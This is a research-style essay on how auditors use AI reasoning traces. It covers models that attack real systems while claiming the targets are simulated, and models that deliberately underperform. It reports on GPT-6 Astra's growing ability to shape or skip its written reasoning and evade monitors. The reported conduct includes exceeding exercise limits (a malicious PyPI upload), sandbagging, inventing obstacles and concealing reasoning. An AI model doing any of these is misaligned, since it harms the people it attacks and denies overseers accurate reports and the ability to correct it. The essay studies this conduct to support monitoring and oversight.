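A model may say in its trace that its victims are simulated and then attack them. If it sincerely believes this, it has made a factual mistake, and its conduct reveals little about how it would treat people it knew to be real. But the stated belief may be a rationalisation the model needed in order to continue, in which case its conduct counts against it.

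On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real systems during exercises that were supposed to have no internet access. It said the models appeared to have done so because they believed the targets were part of the simulation. In September, after a fuller investigation, Anthropic withdrew this explanation and admitted that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said.

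The most serious of these incidents also involved Mythos 5, which uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Anthropic showed other copies of the model each command result from the incident in isolation, and the copies classified 79% of the results as probably coming from real systems. During the incident itself, the model clearly labelled its evidence as real in about 1% of its actions.

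Anthropic also replayed the moment just before the model committed to the upload, adding stronger signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the exercise stayed at about 45%. The model's statement about the simulation therefore seems to have had little to do with what it did next.

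The charitable reading still has some support. When Anthropic inserted a line stating that the host was live on the public internet, the model always abandoned its original plan, though in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to carry it out. Inertia may also explain part of the behaviour, since an agent absorbed in a plan could ignore contrary evidence without any pretence. The model stopped at once in 90% of replays when a reminder about scope was the last thing it read, but in only 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier.

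Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat misconduct as important evidence even when the model says it is in a simulation, because the justifications are poor and consistently point in the same direction, and because models also say this when everything around them is real. They cite the company incidents and a September 2026 addendum to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra system card, which covers a model called GPT-6.1 Sol. The addendum reports simulation awareness both in tests and in OpenAI's internal deployment traffic, where the rate was 0.76%. A model that sometimes mistakes real work for a simulation needs to behave acceptably in both.

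This argument is sound whether or not the model was sincere, because a maintainer is no better off if the agent attacking them honestly believes they don't exist. However, the recommendation is harder to apply when the model is right. In 89% of runs in the broader test, GPT-6 Astra correctly stated that its tool results were fabricated. Järviniemi and colleagues left the model out of their main analysis of the incident for this reason, although they note that its attacks still broke the rules of the exercise.

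The cause of the biased reasoning is also unclear. Järviniemi and colleagues, who had no access to Anthropic's training data, suggest that training may favour models that accept convenient conclusions because this helps them finish tasks. Anthropic found examples of biased reasoning in its reinforcement learning transcripts, but the rate did not rise over training, and it could not identify a single root cause. Adding more alignment training reduced the behaviour.

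For auditing, the main danger is that an auditor may believe the model. In Anthropic's tests, new monitors that read traces after the fact missed the PyPI incident because they accepted the model's reasoning that nobody was at risk. They caught Anthropic's other two main incidents, and separate monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught this kind of behaviour. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic responded to the UK AISI findings by saying that its internal systems would have flagged the GitHub attack immediately, and that the underlying failures were not necessarily limited to cyber incidents.

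Anthropic's assurance is plausible for the monitors that block actions, but an evaluator who relies on traces needs another safeguard. The auditor should not accept a model's claim that its environment is simulated unless the evaluator has confirmed it. A second auditor that sees only the actions could also catch cases where the model's explanation misled the first.

### Models that fail on purpose

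A model that recognises a test of dangerous abilities could also sandbag, or deliberately underperform, which would make it look less capable rather than better behaved. In December 2025, UK AISI published a study of ten methods for detecting sandbagging. One team fine-tuned five models, some of which underperformed under certain conditions, and another team had to identify those models.

The second team could not reliably tell the sandbagging models from the honest ones. Methods that relied only on what the models wrote failed when a model imitated a weaker one well. Reading the trace has the same limitation, since a good imitation would contain the kind of mistakes a weaker model makes and no admission of holding back. A trace can expose sandbagging when the model discusses its plan, as in some of the earlier experiments, but honest-looking errors cannot rule it out. This matters for current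 models too, because OpenAI has expressed doubts about whether it could detect sandbagging in GPT-6 Astra.

Further training worked better, and a single correct demonstration of the task was enough to restore the sandbagging models to full performance. But the same training sometimes also improved the honest models, so a higher score did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. UK AISI therefore recommended that developers use such training to remove any sandbagging before they measure what a model can do.

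## GPT-6 Astra and the weakening of the trace as evidence

The doubt about detecting sandbagging in GPT-6 Astra comes from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published with the model on September 3. The card also reports that Astra's chain of thought is substantially harder to monitor than those of OpenAI's earlier models. OpenAI and UK AISI now track two abilities that help explain this change.

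CoT controllability is a model's ability to follow instructions about its chain of thought. It matters because auditors trust a trace partly on the assumption that the model wrote it as working notes, not for a reader. A model that can shape its trace on request might also do so without being asked, which makes a harmless-looking trace weaker evidence that nothing is wrong.

As models get better at solving tasks without written reasoning (no-CoT capability), fewer kinds of misconduct require them to write anything down, which weakens Korbak and colleagues' argument from necessity.

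### How little control earlier models had

In March 2026, OpenAI and researchers at several universities released CoT-Control, a set of more than 13,000 tasks described in OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*. Each task combines a problem from an established benchmark with an instruction about the chain of thought, such as writing it only in lowercase letters. The score is the share of traces in which the model follows the instruction.

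All 13 models in the study were bad at controlling their reasoning. They controlled their final answers much better, scoring 37.8–69.3%, according to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*. Misunderstanding the instruction does not explain the failures. GPT-5.2 was told to avoid the word "XOR" but used it several times, remarked on this, and then used it four more times.

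Press reports disagree about the highest score. The Decoder gives 36.1%, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while Shivam, in *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests*, gives about 15.4% for a list of models that includes Claude 3.7 Sonnet. OpenAI presents 15.4% as the maximum for "any current frontier model" it tested. It probably did not count Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then a year old, as current, so both figures can be right.

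Larger open-weight models had somewhat more control, though the effect tapered off with size. Control fell when models reasoned for longer. It also fell during reinforcement learning, by more than a factor of ten in one small model that the researchers tracked as it trained on mathematics. Telling models they were being monitored raised their scores by at most four percentage points.

OpenAI concluded that controllability was unlikely to pose a major risk to monitoring at the time, but said it did not know why control was so low or whether it would stay low. It began reporting the measure in its system cards as an early warning. The first score it reported, for GPT-5.4 Thinking, was 0.3% on traces of 10,000 characters.

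### Astra's control over its reasoning

Six months later, GPT-6 Astra followed the instruction 60.9% of the time on traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5 Thinking. OpenAI found the increase on all three sets of questions it used and for all eight types of instruction. In one example, the models had to alternate uppercase and lowercase letters while solving a physics problem. All three solved it, but only Astra kept to the pattern.

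UK AISI ran its own test before the release and found that Astra complied on 93% of samples, compared with 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The tests differ, so these figures are not comparable with OpenAI's, but both tests show a large increase.

OpenAI compares traces of similar length because an instruction is harder to follow over a longer trace. If a model's slips in following an instruction were independent and equally likely at any point in the text, a model that completed 1,000 tokens without a slip 60.9% of the time would complete 5,000 without one about 8% of the time (0.609⁵), and 10,000 less than 1% of the time. Real slips probably cluster, so control may fall more slowly. OpenAI saw Astra follow complex instructions in some very long traces, but UK AISI found that its control still diminished significantly with length.

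CoT-Control measures whether a model can follow harmless instructions about its trace, such as one about capital letters, because researchers cannot easily observe whether it can keep a plan out of the trace. OpenAI warns that the test could overestimate or underestimate a model's ability to hide a plan in this way.

### What Astra can do without writing

Researchers express no-CoT capability as a 50% time horizon, like the one METR estimates for agents, except that the model has to answer immediately. A model with a 30-minute horizon correctly answers about half of the problems that would take a person 30 minutes.

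The largest estimates of the change come from two groups. UK AISI used competition mathematics and supplied its results for OpenAI's system card. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports Astra's results on 37 benchmarks, including chess puzzles, science questions and programming. It comes from the group that earlier studied no-CoT capability in *Think Fast*.

| Model | Tasks | 50% no-CoT horizon |
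|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | UK AISI's competition mathematics | 3.6 minutes |
| GPT-6 Astra | UK AISI's competition mathematics | 30.9 minutes |
| GPT-5.5 | *Think Fast*, short answers | 3.0 minutes |
| GPT-6 Astra | *Think Fast*, short answers, no adjustment | 2.5 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | The same, with ten imaginary harder benchmarks | 18.7 minutes |
| GPT-6 Astra | The same, without the benchmarks it had nearly mastered | 9.2 minutes |

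UK AISI warns that its estimate for Astra may be too high if the model saw some of the problems in training. *Think Fast*, by contrast, had too few tasks hard enough to show where Astra starts to fail, since the model scored at least 98% on ten of the paper's benchmarks.

The curve they fitted to the results gives a success rate of 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*), where *t* is the human time, *h* is the horizon, and *k* sets how steeply success falls. With the real benchmarks alone, *h* is 2.5 hours and *k* is 0.276. This would mean Astra could, without writing anything, solve 27% of tasks that take a person 96 hours. That is hard to believe of a model that solved only 15% of the suite's KenKen number puzzles, which take people minutes.

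The researchers therefore added ten imaginary benchmarks, with tasks of 2 to 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would fail all of them. This lowered the horizon to 18.7 minutes and raised *k* to 0.554. A reader of the post questioned the assumption, and it does look too harsh for the shortest of these tasks. On the new curve, Astra has a 26% chance of completing a two-hour task, where the researchers had assumed zero. The result also depends heavily on how many imaginary benchmarks they add. With one, the median estimate is more than an hour, and with 20 it is between 13 and 28 minutes.

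They estimate Astra's horizon at 8 minutes to an hour, most likely 15 to 40 minutes, which agrees with UK AISI's figure. Their median forecast in *Think Fast*, which used data up to April 2026, was that horizons could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. If the new estimate is right, Astra passed 7 minutes more than a year early and may have reached 30 minutes about three years early.

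The horizons are so imprecise that the interval for GPT-5.5, from under a minute to 62 minutes, contains the whole range for Astra. The raw scores are better evidence of a real jump. Without written reasoning, Astra did at least as well as GPT-5.5 on 33 of the 37 benchmarks. It scored 77% on competition mathematics, compared with 39% for GPT-5.5, and 92% on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual pattern puzzles, compared with 28%. The researchers used a different system prompt for Astra, but that is unlikely to account for gains of that size.

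A model also fails half the tasks at its 50% horizon. *Think Fast* puts Astra's 80% horizon at only about a minute and a half. An agent that relied on unwritten reasoning for half-hour problems would solve five in a row about 3% of the time, unless it could see its mistakes and try again. But many of the acts described in earlier sections, such as returning the values a test expects or searching for a published solution, would take a person only a few minutes to think of. Auditors can no longer assume that such acts will leave evidence in the trace.

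### Monitorability when nobody asked the model to resist

Controllability and no-CoT capability are warning signs that an auditor might miss something. OpenAI also measured what GPT-5.6 Sol missed as an auditor, using the monitorability suite it had introduced in 2025 and the g-mean² score. OpenAI ran these tests under ordinary conditions, without encouraging Astra to avoid monitoring.

| What the auditor could read | Astra's score compared with GPT-5.6 Sol's |
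|---|---|
| The trace | Lower at most trace lengths, with a smaller gap for long traces |
| The actions and outputs | Higher |
| Both | Lower at most lengths |

Most of the fall came from shorter traces. At medium reasoning effort, Astra's traces were much shorter than GPT-5.6 Sol's and more often empty or nearly empty. When OpenAI compared long traces of equal length, the gap largely closed on several tests, including the impossible coding tasks. An evaluator might recover some of the lost evidence by running the model at higher effort. That would not help if the model writes little in ordinary use, because the evaluator would be auditing it at a setting where it writes more.

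The gap remained even in long traces on two tests, one on destructive actions and the other on health questions in which the patient had expressed an opinion. OpenAI's change to the prompt altered Astra's answers, but Astra gave an apparently independent reason for them in its trace. The same thing happened in the hint experiments, where a model followed the professor's suggestion but wrote only about chemistry.

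Astra's wording was also sometimes harder to judge. Its short traces from the impossible coding tasks often described a workaround as ordinary code organisation, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol's described bypassing the limit more plainly. OpenAI does not take this as proof of deliberate concealment. UK AISI could generally follow Astra's reasoning, but found its style more compressed than that of earlier models, with more unclear phrases. An auditor based on GPT-5.6 Sol may also interpret Sol's writing better than Astra's, which would exaggerate the difference between the two models.

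The improvement in what Astra's actions revealed is partly real. On two tests, its answers more often acknowledged what had influenced them. A third test asked the models to leak confidential figures unnoticed, and Astra scored better there only because it was less skilful at disguising the figures.

### Monitorability when OpenAI told the model to resist

In separate tests, OpenAI instructed Astra to do something forbidden and, in many cases, to hide it from the auditor. OpenAI usually removed these instructions from the transcript before the auditor read it. The results show what Astra can do when instructed, but they don't measure how often it would do the same without instructions.

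| Forbidden task | Auditor that read only the trace | Auditor that also read the actions |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotaging a replica of OpenAI's own services | Missed Astra much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol | A specialised auditor missed almost nothing |
| Escaping from a sandbox | Missed some escapes, mainly at low reasoning effort | Missed none |
| Attacking a decoy server | Missed some attacks | Caught every attack |
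| Answering questions about dangerous knowledge wrongly on purpose | Caught less than 11% | The first layer of OpenAI's usual monitoring caught almost none |

In the first three, the actions were incriminating enough to make up for an uninformative trace. The exception was the company's full monitoring system, which sometimes detected the sabotage but gave it too low a priority to alert the security team immediately.

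When OpenAI told Astra to attack in the decoy test but did not tell it to hide anything, the auditor caught every attack from the trace. When OpenAI added only a notice that an auditor was reading the chain of thought, Astra wrote much less and the auditor caught substantially fewer attacks. GPT-5.6 Sol did not react this way. Astra's reaction is more worrying than the results with explicit instructions, because an agent in ordinary use could easily learn that its developer monitors it. However, the same kind of notice made no clear difference in the sandbagging test.

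#### Deliberate underperformance

Sandbagging was the hardest misconduct to catch. OpenAI told both models to underperform on WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge, and their accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. The auditor then looked at questions that a model answered correctly without the instruction but incorrectly with it. When OpenAI also told the models to avoid detection, an auditor that read the traces caught nearly 100% of GPT-5.6 Sol's deliberate errors but less than 11% of Astra's.

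On a set of 50 software tasks, the corresponding figure for Astra was zero. The first layer of OpenAI's usual monitoring, which reads the whole transcript, caught 2.1%. OpenAI concluded that if Astra tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably." The usual monitoring had also caught almost none of GPT-5.6 Sol's deliberate errors on WMDP, but the specialised auditor that had worked on that model failed on Astra.

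OpenAI found a related problem with the monitorability tests. On the impossible coding tasks, the auditor caught fewer of Astra's hacks when the prompt asked the model to be harder to monitor. Asking it to be easier to monitor did not improve detection. A low monitorability score is therefore informative, but a high one could overstate how easy the model is to monitor if the model had a reason to distort the result.

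In November, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had underperformed on safety research tasks without being asked to. *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's account. Researchers noticed that Astra abandoned working solutions and reported obstacles that did not exist or that it had created. Most of the traces contained no obvious decision to underperform, and OpenAI's monitors did not flag the behaviour as misaligned.

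The researchers then gave Astra matched coding tasks that differed in stated purpose. It met about 10% of the hidden criteria when the task was described as safety research and about 16% when it was described as capabilities work. Telling the model to be careful widened the gap by half. Marcus Williams of OpenAI said there was no evidence that the underperformance was strategic, and thought the model might find the tasks suspicious but avoid openly refusing them.

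His explanation is plausible, and some traces did contain brief ethical doubts. The controlled comparison established that the stated purpose affected the work, but without more informative traces, an evaluator can only guess why.

### Why the trace became less informative

OpenAI is "fairly confident" that it did not put significant direct pressure on Astra's chain of thought by grading it. It found that controllability rose during reinforcement learning, and that this rise correlated with the increase in no-CoT capability. This contradicts the expectation from March, when reinforcement learning had lowered controllability in a 7-billion-parameter model. That single experiment was never strong evidence about a frontier training run.

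OpenAI followed this up in November with its study of models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra. The study identified four causes: pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and model-generated data. Pretraining is the most troubling for auditors, because better text prediction is a large part of what makes a model more capable. A developer could avoid a harmful architecture or filter its data, but it is unlikely to choose a weaker base model to keep its traces readable.

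Saving computing power is also a factor, according to Inc. Russia's account of the study. Long traces slow down every request and make it more expensive, so developers have a commercial reason to prefer models that write less, even if none of them wants a model that is harder to monitor.

The study also warns against inferring too much from controllability. In some tests, models with more control over their traces were no better at getting past an auditor. Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at both controlling its trace and getting past an auditor, but a comparison of two models cannot show that one ability caused the other.

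#### What is known about recurrence

A model with recurrent depth runs some of its layers more than once before writing the next token. It can then perform more reasoning steps in sequence without putting them into words, which weakens the argument from necessity.

Shortly before the launch, The Information reported that OpenAI had built Astra partly with a technique that makes the model more capable but hides some of its reasoning. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called the report "confused". According to Infobae's *OpenAI admite que GPT-6 Astra reduce la capacidad humana para vigilar* (2026), he gave no details and did not deny that the model used greater depth.

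OpenAI states in the system card that it is "quite confident" that architectural changes do not account for the increase in controllability. That leaves open how much they contributed to no-CoT capability, which recurrence would be expected to affect. The November study found that architecture can matter, so some contribution is plausible. But a sharp increase in no-CoT scores does not prove that Astra uses recurrence.

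Pachocki co-wrote the 2025 position paper by Korbak and colleagues, which urged developers to measure and report monitorability. He has warned against a race towards models that nobody can monitor, according to The Next Web's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026). The article notes that under the EU's code of practice, AI developers file such reports with the EU's AI Office. If those reports stated how much computation a model can do between readable tokens, they would settle much of the argument about recurrence without making the design public.

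### Fewer serious flags and no hidden codes

A model can be harder to monitor without behaving worse. OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks with Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol and had its monitoring system rate the results. The system flagged Astra 34 times for serious misconduct, such as deleting data without permission or disabling monitoring, and flagged Sol 73 times.

The monitoring system reads traces, so fewer flags could also mean that the auditor missed more of Astra's misconduct. But this would explain the whole difference only if the auditor's recall on Astra were less than half its recall on GPT-5.6 Sol. Serious misconduct of this kind usually appears in the actions, and Astra's actions revealed more than its predecessor's in the monitorability tests, so most of the improvement is probably real. The fall in minor flags, from 19.46% of tasks to 13.62%, is less reliable because these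 flags include kinds of deception that an auditor may recognise only from the trace.

Astra may also have behaved better because it recognised some tasks as tests. Its traces showed this awareness in 9.6% of runs, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI excluded tasks where either model mentioned being tested, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. However, this check would miss cases where a model recognised a test without writing it down.

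OpenAI also found no sign that Astra can hide reasoning in text about something else. It gave the model mathematics problems that took 1,000 to 32,000 tokens to solve and asked it to work on them secretly during a software task. Astra solved some of them, but an auditor with the whole transcript detected the mathematics every time. The auditor knew to look for irrelevant mathematics, which made detection easier than it would be for an auditor who did not know what the model might be doing.

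OpenAI infers from this that the risk may be largely confined to misconduct that requires no written reasoning. That goes a little too far, because a task can require a long trace without requiring any incriminating sentence in it. Duzan and Stickland's models, for example, traced an airline's connections in writing and then gave price as the reason for their choice. The result still makes it unlikely that Astra could fully plan something complicated without leaving evidence.

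The advantage may not last. According to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI's next flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, is better than GPT-6 Astra in some tests at evading auditors that read only the chain of thought, and it shows more signs of evaluation awareness. Auditors that also read the actions could still catch particular attempts at sabotage and escape. These results fit the wider weakening that Taylor and colleagues reported in December.

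### What could supplement the trace

The most practical supplement is monitoring actions along with traces, which OpenAI now does for all of Astra's work with tools, both inside the company and for customers. This should catch most overt damage, but it will not catch much sandbagging, where the actions are just mediocre work. Controlled comparisons like the one on safety research look more promising for detecting sandbagging, because they can expose a difference in performance even when no single run looks suspicious.

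Another option is to read a model's internal activations. Researchers record the activations under known conditions, for example when the model answers honestly and when it follows an instruction to underperform. They then train a small classifier to tell the two sets apart and run it on new cases. The classifier does not rely on the model's written reasoning, so it could in principle detect awareness or intent that the trace omits.

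Methods that rely on activations are limited by their training examples. A model that deliberately underperforms because a researcher told it to may have different activations from one that does so without being told, and nobody has a reliable collection of examples of the latter. For now, these methods are better suited to screening, as in the system that OpenAI described in October, than to replacing traces.

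OpenAI is also considering confessions, in which a model reports its own misconduct, and training that encourages readable reasoning without rewarding concealment. Confessions would have to improve on the answers UK AISI received when it asked models about their cheating. Training for readability has a drawback already seen in Fu and colleagues' experiment, because a developer who rewards disclosure can no longer treat the disclosure score as an independent measurement.

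None of these methods replaces a good trace. Infobae reports that Ryan Greenblatt, who helped investigate the Hugging Face incident, said the investigation would have been much harder without the agents' chains of thought. Outside evaluators may already see less of a model's reasoning. In UK AISI's tests of Astra, up to 80% of reasoning summaries were missing from long simulated cyber runs, and the institute intends to use such summaries for monitoring in its cyber evaluations. OpenAI could fix the missing summaries much more easily than it could make the model write more.

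OpenAI has promised not to accept a further decline in monitoring "beyond a limit" unless it finds new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to unfamiliar situations. The system card gives no figure for the limit, so outsiders cannot tell how close GPT-6.2 Astra has come to it.
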